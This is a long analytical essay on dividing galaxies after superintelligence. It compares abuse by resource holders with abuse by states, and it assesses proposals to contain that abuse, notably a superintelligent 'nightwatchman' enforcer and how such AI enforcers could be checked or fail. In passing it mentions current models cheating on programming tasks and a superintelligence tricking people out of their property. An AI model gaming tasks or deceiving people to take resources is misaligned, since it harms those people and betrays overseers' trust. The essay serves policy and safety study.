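Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, would rather keep existing institutions. Their view, which they call long-term liberalism, would extend markets under democratic government to other stars, with AI systems taking part in both. In their picture, some planets would govern themselves with little outside input. Planets would belong to federations, which would in turn belong to larger ones, with weaker rules at each wider level.

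They oppose giving everyone an equal share because dividing a resource among too many owners makes it costly to assemble enough of it to use, and lets a few stubborn owners block everyone else. They prefer medium-sized holdings with clear titles, even if whoever arrives first keeps them. They expect trade to move resources to the people who can use them best, as it did after Rockefeller's early dominance in oil. They also expect democracies to break up companies that grow too powerful.

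But Goldstein and Salib also predict, elsewhere in the same paper, that AI will make bargaining far easier. If they are right, owners of small equal shares could easily combine them, which would make the case against equal shares much weaker. The oil example also depends on a government with the power to break up Standard Oil, and the first owner of a galaxy might not be subject to any such government.

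Harff's results on autocracies suggest that democracy is a more promising protection against atrocity. Goldstein and Salib add that leaders who need many supporters have reason to provide things that benefit everyone. But they recognise that anyone with enough computers could wreck elections by cheaply copying AI systems to create more voters. They consider limiting the combined vote of AI systems or how fast these systems reproduce. They also consider denying the vote to AI systems built to obey a particular person, since their votes would duplicate that person's.

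That last rule would protect elections, but it would leave the most obedient digital minds without a vote. The paper leaves open whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally, but if those minds can suffer, they will need some other protection. The rules of the widest federations, as Goldstein and Salib describe them, are mainly meant to keep peace between members, so they might protect people attacked by their own government no better than the Westphalian order did.

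### Would anyone still own a galaxy?

All these plans assume that human claims to property or territory will still hold after superintelligence arrives. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is naive. In *On owning galaxies* (2026), he argues that property rights are entries in government databases and last only as long as somebody powerful enforces them. The Spanish, for example, had better weapons than the Aztecs and took their gold. A superintelligence with its own goals would have no reason to give people the universe because they held share certificates. If it felt bound by contracts, it could easily trick people into signing everything away. If it cared about humanity, it would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built.

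Alexander replied that if AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything, but that property might survive and this possibility is worth planning for. Companies now train AI to follow a written specification, with rules such as serving users well and obeying the law. If that method works for superintelligence, the new economy could grow out of the old one. The people in charge would be rich and would want to keep their money, and events would move too fast for anyone to organise a revolution.

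Critics answered that current models still cheat on programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed their rules. Another critic asked what would stop a whole company from aligning AI to its own interests at everyone else's expense. Alexander admitted that no existing alignment method works in every situation, but argued that if people survive, somebody must have found one that does, and it could be this one.

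Lermen is right that a property title is worthless if nobody will enforce it, but the powerful do not always take what they can. Many African states too weak to defend their borders kept them for decades because other governments had reasons to recognise them. Lermen considers whether many AI systems might respect one another's property in the same way, but he sees no reason for them to include humans. Weak African states at least had votes at the United Nations, and larger powers competed for their support.

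The dispute bears on who might commit atrocities. If Lermen is right, there will be no human shareholders to restrain, and the danger will come from the AI itself. If Alexander is right, superintelligent machines will enforce property titles, and owners will be more secure than any ruler in history.

### What space law says now

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 governs claims beyond Earth, and more than 110 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or by any other means, so a government cannot lawfully annex Mars or a galaxy. Most space lawyers think the ban also covers private claims to land in space, because a private title needs a state to recognise and enforce it, though some people have argued that the word "national"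 leaves private owners free to make such claims.

The treaty is less clear about material that somebody digs up. In 2015 the United States passed a law letting its citizens own resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison is weaker if a company can dismantle an entire asteroid.

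The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further than the 1967 treaty. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that it treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international regime to manage them for all countries. Fewer than twenty states have joined, and none of the three leading space powers is among them. Who owns resources in space could become an urgent question long before anyone reaches another star. Forethought warns that a country or company that seized unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority.

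Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies and citizens do in space, and requires them to authorise and continually supervise private activities there. Article VIII gives the state that registers a spacecraft continuing jurisdiction over it and "any personnel" on board, even after it lands on another world. A settler who arrived on a registered ship would therefore still be subject to her country's law, and so would the ship's owner.

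These duties conflict with the idea of a share whose holder answers to nobody. But a state can leave the treaty with a year's notice, and it could do little to supervise a settlement whose replies take centuries to arrive unless it had machines there to do it. The drafters also had astronauts in mind when they wrote about personnel. If a probe carried a billion digital minds, the treaty would give the registering state jurisdiction over the hardware, but it does not make clear whether the minds would count as personnel or cargo.

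## Would abuse inside a share be worse than abuse inside a state?

The history of states is a good guide to how a share's owner might behave only where the owner's position resembles a ruler's. The table compares the two positions on six features that affect abuse. It assumes that no outside law operates inside the share and that the share's machines obey the owner.

| Feature | Ruler of a state | Holder of a share | Is the share more dangerous? |
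|---|---|---|---|
| Need for subjects' labour | Needs soldiers, workers and taxpayers | Could use machines for everything | Probably, though forced labour would lose its purpose |
| Mortality | Dies, and a successor may relent | Might live indefinitely | Yes, if people can stop ageing or copy minds |
| Revolt | Has to fear it, because soldiers may change sides | Could make it almost impossible | Yes, if the machines stay obedient |
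| Outsiders' knowledge | Refugees and reporters reveal a lot | Could hide everything, or have to accept constant inspection | Unclear, because it depends on the terms |
| Cost of rescue | High, but neighbours sometimes pay it | Might be far higher | Probably, but nobody has fought a war between stars |
| Power to create victims | Depends on human births | Needs only energy and hardware | Yes, if digital minds can suffer |

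### What a ruler needs from his subjects

The best evidence on the first feature comes from oil. When a government kills, jails or frightens taxpayers, it loses much less money if it is funded by oil than if it is funded by taxes. DeMeritt and Young's *A political economy of human rights* (2013) tested whether this makes oil-funded governments more repressive, using data on 141 countries between 1977 and 1999. It scored governments on killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and compared countries that got more than a third of their export revenue from fuel with the rest. The fuel exporters were more repressive, even after the researchers accounted for democracy, income, war, violent dissent and the previous year's repression.

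The effect was largest in the middle of the scale. Exporting fuel raised the chance of a score of 4 out of 8 by about 6 percentage points, but the chance of the worst score by only 0.1. This is evidence that oil money makes ordinary repression more common, but it is little evidence about extermination. DeMeritt and Young suspect that rulers with oil still hold back because severe repression might provoke a revolt later, but a holder with obedient machines would not have that worry.

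Oil also seems to keep dictators in power. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) cites a synthesis of 29 studies that found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. It also notes that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy between 1960 and 2008. Sceptics reply that dictatorships may simply pump more oil, but Ross answers that bad governments scare off investors and so tend to extract less, which would make oil's effect look weaker than it is.

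Still, almost all of this research is observational, and the effect on dictatorships seems to have emerged only after the 1970s. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2018), reported considerable disagreement about how resource wealth causes the problems that most studies find.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that if machines do all the work, the people who control them will have little economic reason to educate anyone else or listen to them. This is plausible, but it goes well beyond the evidence from oil, because every oil state still needs human engineers, officials and soldiers. In December 1989 Romania's army joined the protesters it had been shooting at, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day. Machines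 would refuse orders to shoot protesters only if somebody had built them to.

However, a ruler who needs people may still treat them badly. Leopold's officials took hostages in the Congo because they needed villagers to gather rubber, and American planters enslaved people to pick cotton. A holder whose machines did every job would have no economic reason to do either. So AI could remove a motive for slavery as well as a restraint on killing, and the overall effect would depend on what else the holder wanted.

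Fear might also be a weaker motive for killing inside a share. Most of the rulers on Harff's list killed while they were struggling to win or keep power, and a holder nobody could overthrow would have no rebels to destroy. This is the best reason to think shares might be safer than states, although Mao was secure in power during China's famine.

### Time, secrecy and new victims

A ruler's death has ended or softened some of the worst regimes, and people living under a holder who never aged could not hope for that. Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that released about 1.2 million prisoners. China's leaders abandoned much of Mao's programme within a few years of his death. But a ruler's death does not always help, since North Korea has passed from father to son twice without becoming free.

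Revolt has been a less reliable remedy against the most controlling governments. David Althaus and colleagues point out in an online essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and that it took foreign armies to remove Hitler and the Khmer Rouge. They expect advanced AI to make resistance even harder by improving surveillance, propaganda and censorship. Their conclusion is hard to dispute if AI does what its owner wants.

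Outsiders could know either less or more about abuse inside a share than about abuse inside a state. Refugees from East Pakistan and Cambodia described what they had seen, but a digital mind could not flee across a border. But a holder might receive the share only on condition that AI inspectors could examine every computer in it, which would reveal more than any journalist or refugee could.

Even if outsiders knew about abuse, they might not act. Althaus and colleagues list several reasons, including respect for other cultures, the value people place on autonomy, and doubt about whether digital minds matter morally. The first two were already reasons for leaving states alone, and the third would make a share's inhabitants even easier to ignore.

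The power to create victims has no close precedent. Slaveholders in the United States profited from the births of enslaved children, but they had to wait years for each child to grow up. A regime that sets out to destroy a group can kill only as many people as the group contains. The holder of a share could copy one mind a billion times, run the copies faster than a human brain, and restore any that died. Past death tolls therefore set no upper limit on what a cruel holder could do. But if people could tell which machines feel nothing, the same technology might let a holder who wanted servants build only those.

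### Indifference, profit and cruelty

Most people would not torture anyone, whatever powers they had, but a holder could cause a great deal of suffering without wanting to. According to Forethought, people kill more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. Few farmers or customers want the animals to suffer, but they do want cheap meat, and the animals can't organise or go on strike. Digital minds might be in the same position if it were cheaper to run them in misery.

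Nobody knows whether abuse inside a share would be worse than abuse inside a state. Contented workers might be more productive than suffering ones, and unfeeling machines might be cheaper than either. But someone might discover that the quickest way to train a useful mind involves something like pain. If the share's holder cared only about profit, payments like those Forethought suggests could cover the extra cost of a kinder method.

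Sadists are a harder problem because they want suffering. Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, defines sadism as wanting more suffering for its own sake, including suffering the sadist thinks is deserved. He distinguishes it from spite, which aims to frustrate other people's wishes whether or not they suffer. He thinks that, by default, anyone is very unlikely to cause suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism. He also worries that research on the subject could spread the idea.

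How a division is organised affects how many sadists would have power. Ruthless people have an advantage in seizing power, so they are overrepresented among dictators. Giving every living person a share would avoid that selection, but it would give a share to every sadist. If only one person in 10,000 wanted victims, ten billion shares would include a million such owners. That rate is invented, but even a very low one would leave many cruel owners. Each would control far less than a dictator who received a share for his whole country.

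### Retribution

Some people would cause suffering because they believed it was right. Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means. By their count, such people helped drive eight of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 and account for 69 percent of all deaths from mass violence in that period. Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, is one of the two exceptions.

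The researchers acknowledge that these figures depend heavily on how they classified each case. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that people who consider themselves rational and benevolent can also take part in mass killing. The commenter's example was the slaughter of 500,000 to 1 million suspected communists in Indonesia in 1965–66, with Western encouragement and intelligence support. Those killings are a good reason not to look for danger only among people with obviously extreme beliefs.

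In an earlier pilot survey, Althaus asked whether people should create hell to punish all sinners if it didn't exist. Twenty-two percent of religious participants agreed at least tentatively. He reported this in one sentence of an online comment, without a sample size, so it is weak evidence about religious people in general.

Althaus and colleagues then ran a larger survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed only 1,084 responses, after removing people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave no valid age or contradicted themselves badly. For example, they removed anyone whose answers added up to more than 110 percent when asked how many people deserve extremely happy lives and how many deserve unbearable pain forever.

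Their main measure counted only participants who agreed that people should create a hell if none existed, chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the most evil people, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Between 11 and 14 percent of participants met all three criteria in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 percent did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion cannot be the whole explanation, because most people in China are atheist or agnostic.

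Requiring three consistent answers was sensible, because in Pakistan 51 percent agreed with the statement about hell but only 10.5 percent gave all three answers. Even so, just 13 percent of the Pakistani participants met the inclusion criteria, and the online samples did not represent their countries. Some people may have answered quickly for the money and meant only that they disapprove of evil. A stricter sample of 748 gave similar but somewhat milder results.

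The survey shows that some people do not find the idea of eternal torture abhorrent, but it does not measure how many would carry it out. Most would probably hesitate if they had to watch a victim. Althaus and colleagues reply that with powerful AI, giving the order might be as quick and abstract as answering a survey. They also say they know of no serious theologian who has advocated building a hell, and that most believers would consider it blasphemy.

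### Would wealth, reflection and trade soften these aims?

Someone who owns a galaxy can satisfy almost every selfish wish with a tiny part of it. Even a faint dislike of suffering might then stop him from causing it, because he would give up nothing he would miss. By this reasoning, factory farming continues only because the alternatives are still more expensive or less enjoyable.

Forethought doubts that wealth makes people much more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that income. These figures weaken the hope that rich people will be generous more than the hope that they will be decent, since a billionaire who gives nothing to charity does not usually pay to have strangers tortured. But wealth does not stop someone who thinks torture is just, because it only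 makes punishment more affordable.

Reflection might change such a person's mind. A good AI adviser could show him that the people he hates never did what he blames them for. But he would choose the adviser. Forethought compares this with how politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. Althaus and colleagues imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has overseen thousands of executions. Learning the truth would destroy everything that gave his life meaning, so an AI devoted to his interests might protect his beliefs instead of correcting them.

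Trade is a third hope, since a holder who planned to punish a billion minds might stop if his neighbours offered him enough in return. In a reply to comments on the same essay, a defender of its argument accepted that people who only want conquest could reflect and compromise, but considered fanatics worse because they may see any compromise as a betrayal.

History gives some reason to expect fanatics to bargain. The Nazi government suspended its anti-Jewish laws in Upper Silesia until the agreement covering the region expired, and Stalin and Hitler kept a pact for almost two years before Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. But such bargains may protect people only while the fanatic still needs something, and the holder of a self-sufficient share might not need anything.

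### Hostages made to order

A holder who took no pleasure in suffering might still threaten to cause it. Suppose his neighbour would give up ten star systems to spare a billion minds from torment, and creating those minds would use up a tenth of one system. He threatens to create and torture them unless the neighbour hands over five systems. The neighbour would rather give in than let the torture happen, but giving in would reward the threat, and he or another holder could make the same demand again.

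A policy of never giving in to threats would remove the reward for making them. It works well if everyone believes it, but someone who tests it may have to carry out his threat to protect his own reputation. Governments have faced a similar choice over kidnapping. In 2014 the Islamic State group released French and Spanish hostages, reportedly for ransom, and murdered American and British hostages, whose governments refused to pay. Refusal may have prevented later kidnappings, but it left those captives to be killed.

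Such threats work only against people who care about the victims. Forethought points out that those with the best values may also be least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. Inspection could make the problem worse by letting a holder prove that his hostages exist. Forethought is not sure that holders would agree to a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that such a system would last. Very little public research on these threats exists, partly because teaching people about them may encourage their use.

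### Could digital minds suffer?

The largest dangers in this comparison depend on whether a computer can feel anything. Human settlers could certainly suffer in a share, but their numbers would grow more slowly than those of digital minds.

Functionalists think that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, an exact simulation of a human brain in pain would also be in pain. Functionalists disagree about which processes a mind requires, so they can disagree about whether an AI that works very differently from a brain has one.

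The philosopher John Searle rejected this. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and thought that a simulation of a mind need not feel anything either. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, because brains evolved to keep bodies working. In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. An ordinary computer would then feel almost nothing even while simulating a whole brain, though a machine with different hardware might feel a lot.

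Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers in 2024. The median researcher gave a 25 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and 70 percent by 2100. In 2025, Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 specialists, including philosophers and forecasters, whose median estimate was 50 percent by 2050. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 39 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and about 27 percent rejected or leaned against it.

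These surveys measure opinion in a field with no agreed theory, and people who take digital minds seriously may have been more likely to respond. Their questions were also about experience or consciousness in general, and a mind might see colours without being able to suffer. Still, anyone who wanted to give holders unlimited power over digital minds would need to be very confident that those minds could not suffer, and few of the experts seem that confident.

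### How much harm could a few abusers do?

A simple calculation shows why even a small number of abusers could matter. Suppose that abusers control a fraction *m* of all resources, and everyone else uses theirs well. Each unit of resources produces one unit of good in decent hands and *h* units of harm in an abuser's. Outsiders prevent a fraction *e* of the harm. The net value of the future is then:

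(1 − *m*) − *m* × *h* × (1 − *e*)

The first part is the good that decent holders produce, and the second is the harm that remains after prevention. If abusers control 1 percent of resources, the results are:

| Harm per unit (*h*) | Fraction prevented (*e*) | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.89 |

In the second row, 1 percent of the resources cancels out everything the other 99 percent achieves, but preventing nine-tenths of the harm restores most of the value. The future becomes worse than nothing once *h* exceeds 99 if no harm is prevented, or 990 if 90 percent is.

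Nobody knows the right value of *h*. It could be high if the worst pain is much more intense than the greatest happiness, or if suffering takes fewer resources to produce. It could also be below 1, because a cruel owner might use only a small part of a galaxy for cruelty and leave the rest empty. We also can't infer *m* from the survey about hell, since agreeing with a statement is very different from acting on it.

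Some moral views reject this kind of sum. T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, imagined a worker named Jones who is trapped in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thought we should rescue Jones however many viewers there are, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what he suffers. A follower of Scanlon would also deny that happiness in a thousand galaxies could compensate for torture in one.

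Some people who prioritize preventing suffering believe that no amount of happiness can outweigh the most extreme agony. For them, even the future in the first row could be terrible if its harm were severe enough.

Other views put a ceiling on how much good the future can contain. Forethought explains that the effect of abuse on the future's value then depends on whether the view weighs good and bad together before applying the ceiling. If it does, and bad things do not count for much more than good ones, a little abuse need not spoil a very good future. If it counts them separately, the good may reach its ceiling while the harm keeps growing, and no further happiness can make up for it.

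On all of these views, preventing more of the harm makes the future better if it requires no sacrifice. They differ on how much freedom or happiness elsewhere it would be right to give up for it.

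## Could limits on a share be enforced?

How much abuse outsiders could prevent would depend partly on how soon they heard about it. News of torture in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, could not reach the Milky Way for about 2.5 million years, and help would take at least as long again to arrive. Delays within a galaxy would be shorter, but light still takes more than four years to reach the Sun from the nearest other star. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that empires on Earth held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia.

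The threat of punishment might still deter a ruler who expected to live for billions of years. But he would have millions of years to prepare, and Forethought doubts that anyone would come to punish him. The rulers of neighbouring galaxies would each prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to others.

### Why a rescue might fail

In a 2026 video, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, explains the researcher Beren Millidge's case for defence dominance, the condition in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. A giant laser fired from Andromeda would give no warning, but it would probably miss anything that moved unpredictably, because the attacker would see its target where it had been 2.5 million years earlier and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Projectiles could steer as they approached, but even at 90 percent of the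 speed of light they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and defenders would only have to push them slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, which would make it easy to see, and then fight millions of light years from its supplies.

All this is worse for rescuers than for conquerors. Lasers and projectiles can destroy a settlement but can't free anyone in it, so rescuers would need the fleet, which is the least likely to succeed.

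Defence might be harder than Millidge expects, because the most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy could be too large to dodge an attack. His argument also concerns well-prepared civilisations in separate galaxies, and it is much weaker for a new settlement a few light years from a powerful neighbour.

### How the nightwatchman would work

Forethought's answer is to send an enforcer with the settlers. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does nothing else. Forethought develops AI 2040's brief suggestion of such an enforcer in these steps:

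1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent nightwatchman.
2. When the probe arrives, the nightwatchman stays stronger than anything the settlers build. It watches heavy industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
3. It, or an assistant it trusts, audits how the settlers use computers and other resources, and it stops anything on a list of prohibited activities.
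4. It lets no probe leave for another star without a copy of itself, and blocks launches that break agreed rules against wasteful racing.
5. It accepts changes to its rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote by everyone.

Settlers are prohibited only from seizing other people's property, risking the destruction of the universe, or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. The universe could be at risk because empty space may be unstable. If it is, a sufficiently violent experiment might set off vacuum decay, a bubble of altered physics that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Damon Binder, whom Forethought also cites, estimates a chance of about 25 percent that anyone could ever trigger this deliberately.

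Beyond these prohibitions, the settlers would govern themselves as they liked. They could ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with people in other star systems, and it might collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone.

Because of the word "astronomical", a ruler who enslaved a thousand people would apparently break none of these rules. AI 2040's bans on slavery and torture would protect those people, but enforcing those bans would require much closer surveillance.

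The nightwatchmen would have to leave with the first dangerous probes, because settlers with a head start might outrun or overpower them. Forethought would exempt only probes that posed no threat, such as those that were very slow or could not copy themselves.

The nightwatchmen would also have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be well below one. If people settled a million star systems in each of a billion galaxies, there would be 10^15 nightwatchmen. For the expected number of failures to be 0.01, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be 10^−17.

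That standard makes sense for vacuum decay, where a single failure could kill everyone, but it is stricter than necessary for cruelty. If one nightwatchman in a million failed and a torturer took over each unprotected system, torturers would control a billion systems. That would be horrifying, but the other 99.9999 percent would still be safe.

### The drawbacks Forethought admits

Sending out the nightwatchmen would lock in whatever rules they carried. Forethought worries that a long list of rules that was hard to change could block moral progress, while a short or easily changed list would let dangerous people find ways around it. Forethought recommends long reflection before anyone settles on a final version.

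Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw, so they could all fail in the same way. Using many designs would avoid this but raise the chance that at least one was faulty. If each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, using a single design means a 1 percent chance that every nightwatchman fails. With a hundred independent designs, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that they all do. A single design would therefore be safer against vacuum decay, which one failure could allow, but many designs would be safer against cruelty, because they would leave the same share of settlements unprotected on average while making a failure everywhere at once very unlikely.

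The nightwatchmen would also reduce privacy and self-rule, which some people value for their own sake. Forethought suggests switching them off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart for a disaster in one to reach another. It admits that this would do nothing to prevent suffering, and that most lives might be lived after that point, so a temporary nightwatchman could leave most of the people who ever exist unprotected from their own rulers.

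Above all, Forethought wants a strong guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow list. It would not trust any present government with such powers, since tools for catching terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. Without that guarantee, Forethought would probably oppose the whole scheme.

### Slavery and torture for unfamiliar minds

Existing legal definitions would be hard to apply to digital minds. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as a condition in which someone exercises any of the powers of ownership over a person. A holder who owns the only computers a mind can run on, and can copy, sell or delete it, has more power over it than any planter had over a slave. Read literally, the definition would make every such mind a slave, however kindly its holder treated it. A narrower rule covering only minds that objected would leave out minds designed to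 enjoy their servitude.

The UN's 1984 Convention against Torture covers severe pain inflicted deliberately, with an official's involvement, for purposes such as punishment or extracting a confession. It would not cover a holder who ran a billion minds in misery because that was cheaper. A ban on severe suffering from any cause would cover him, but it would need exceptions. AI 2040 raises the possibility of allowing a bad experience that a very good life requires. Grief might qualify, since people who could not grieve might also be unable to love.

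Recognising suffering may be even harder than defining it. Forethought notes that, from space, computers producing pure pleasure would probably look much the same as computers running copies of human minds. A nightwatchman on the spot could read the programs, but nobody knows how to tell from a program whether it feels anything. The rules would have to adopt a theory of consciousness or hedge between several. If they were wrong about whether ordinary computers can feel, every nightwatchman would make the same mistake, either ignoring victims or shutting down harmless machines.

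Computer scientists have also proved that no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. The nightwatchman could get around this by allowing only programs it could check, but then it would have a say in nearly everything the settlers did with computers. Watching large factories might be enough to catch someone building a weapon that could destroy a galaxy, but it would miss someone torturing a single mind on a small machine.

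Any search for a rare crime also produces many false alarms. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one computation in a million contains suffering and that a test gives the right answer 99.9 percent of the time. Out of a billion computations, the test would catch 999 of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flag about a million others. These mistakes might do little harm, because a nightwatchman could pause a program while it looked more closely, whereas an army that invades because of a false report kills people.

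An AI inspector might threaten privacy less than a human one would. One participant in an online discussion of such schemes pointed out that an AI could search everything, report only what it was looking for, and then lose its memory of the rest. Another replied that governments would still be tempted to use such searches for other purposes once people were used to them.

### Who writes the rules, and who controls the enforcer?

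Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar system for Earth in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). The United States and China might build the artificial superintelligence (ASI) together under a treaty. The ASI would prevent invasions, bioterrorism and genocide and leave ordinary crime to national governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, for example, the ASI would warn Russia that the attack would fail and, if necessary, destroy the weapons without hurting anyone.

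Neyman accepts that the great powers might demand exceptions. China, for example, might agree only if the system let it invade Taiwan, which he would regret. He is hopeful about a compromise because the drafters of the United States Constitution settled their disputes, including one over the slave trade.

His example is less reassuring than he intends. The Constitution barred Congress from ending the slave trade before 1808, and it required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. The states accepted these terms to form a union, but the enslaved people who suffered under them had no say. A ban on genocide could end up with a similar exception if one of the powers drafting it was persecuting a minority.

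The power to change the rules matters as much as the power to write them. Neyman would require a consensus of the major powers but would not name them, so that countries that later declined would not keep their influence. (The UN Charter still lists the Soviet Union as a permanent member of the Security Council.) But requiring consensus gives every major power a veto.

Forethought suggests a vote by everyone but leaves open who should count. It therefore faces the same choice as Goldstein and Salib, between allowing manufactured voters and leaving victims without a vote.

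Amendments would also travel no faster than light, so one adopted on Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda and would never reach settlements that the expansion of the universe had carried out of range. Anyone who learned to forge an amendment could take control of every nightwatchman that received it. The rules in force at launch would therefore matter far more than a new constitution does on Earth, where the next generation can repeal it.

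A system strong enough to stop any ruler could also replace him. To reduce this danger, Neyman considers having one AI decide what to do, another check that the decision is authorized, and a third carry it out. He also considers separate American and Chinese systems that would oversee each other's countries, but he leaves open how they would settle a disagreement about Taiwan.

One reader of his essay doubted that anyone could build a politically neutral nightwatchman. Researchers have found that training a language model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly in general, and the reader inferred that training an AI to be a good nightwatchman would probably give it other values and goals too. This is only an analogy, but it bears directly on the guarantee Forethought wants.

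Forethought hopes that mathematical proofs about software will help provide the guarantee. Such a proof can show that a program meets its specification. It could show that a nightwatchman will follow a definition of astronomical suffering exactly as written, but not that the definition is right.

### Other ways to limit a holder

**Delay.** People could put off settling other stars until they understood the risks better. Forethought suggests that any new space law should require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or claims to resources there. Other restrictions could take effect only if an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Waiting would lose very little, since the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the part of the universe we can affect shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year. But one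 country or company that broke the agreement could gain an enormous lead. *Introducing Plan A* cites a discouraging precedent, the New START nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

**Resources could be released in stages.** AI 2040's supplement considers distributing 10 percent of resources at first, another 10 percent after a century, and another 10 percent after a millennium. A critic of the scenario would first allocate everything within 1,000 light years, then one shell at a time, each 1,000 light years thick. If resources were spread evenly through space, the second release would contain seven times as much as the first, and the third nineteen times as much. Holders would therefore have more to lose by misbehaving as time went on, at least until the last release.

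Another suggestion is to start inside the solar system, increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and watching how they use each increase. News would then take hours to arrive instead of millennia. But someone would still have to stop holders from taking the next region of space without permission. People might also copy themselves to claim more shares, so the rules would probably have to count all copies of a person as one.

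**Inalienable shares.** The law could forbid owners to sell their shares, as it already forbids people to sell their organs. The ban would have to cover indirect sales too, such as thousand-year leases and loans secured on a galaxy. It would keep a few rich buyers from collecting galaxies and prevent a kind owner from selling to a cruel one. But it would do nothing about an owner who was cruel from the start, and it would prevent his neighbours from buying him out.

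**Mutual inspection.** In AI 2040, the United States and China move their AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it thinks the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisively dangerous. That might be enough to prevent a surprise attack, but it would be much less adequate for preventing torture, because 1.5 percent of a galaxy's computers could hold far more victims than there are people on Earth.

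Each government in that scenario inspects the other because it fears for its own safety. Two holders with cruel habits would have no such reason to expose each other. Inspectors from several holders would be harder to fool or bribe, especially if they made random visits and no single group controlled all the evidence. But they could still collude, and they would need somebody strong enough to get them in.

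**Payment.** Neighbours who paid a holder to treat minds well would have to check that he did. Forethought illustrates how hard that could be at a distance with a deal between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl uses some of his resources to create the pure pleasure that Andy values, and Andy promises to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out two million years later, after doing his part the whole time. The same could happen to anyone who paid a distant holder to be kind. A nightwatchman could enforce the contract, but it could also forbid the cruelty directly. Payment would be more useful for improving lives beyond the legal minimum.

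**A world government.** A democratic government over everyone could give the people in each share courts, elections and a police force that the holder did not control. Neyman imagines countries choosing to form one, much as the American states did, after his system had made the world safe. Forethought warns that one could also emerge without much choice, because superintelligent labour might soon make up more than 99 percent of the economy, and the board of the project controlling it would then decide what happened next.

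To limit that danger, Forethought wants major new institutions to lapse unless people renew them, as Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, began under temporary agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in it. But expiry can also remove protections. Jews in German Upper Silesia lost their protection from Nazi anti-Jewish laws when a treaty expired in 1937. A world government would also have trouble governing other galaxies from Earth. It would need trustworthy agents in each settlement, and if those were superintelligent machines, it would face most of the same problems as the nightwatchman.

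### How the designs would cope with old failures

States have repeatedly failed to protect people in other countries for four reasons. They enforced rules against enemies but not allies, powerful governments blocked action, they lost leverage over a ruler once he had what he wanted, and conquerors claimed to be rescuers. The table shows how these problems apply to each design.

| Design | Selective enforcement | Veto held by the powerful | Leverage lost after the grant | Humanitarian pretexts |
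|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightwatchman | Unlikely if the rules treat everyone alike | Returns when people write or amend the rules | Kept, because the enforcer stays | Unlikely if it cannot exceed its rules |
| Delay | Likely, because someone must stop early launches | Likely, if launches need unanimous approval | Only postponed | A strong state could block rivals in the name of safety |
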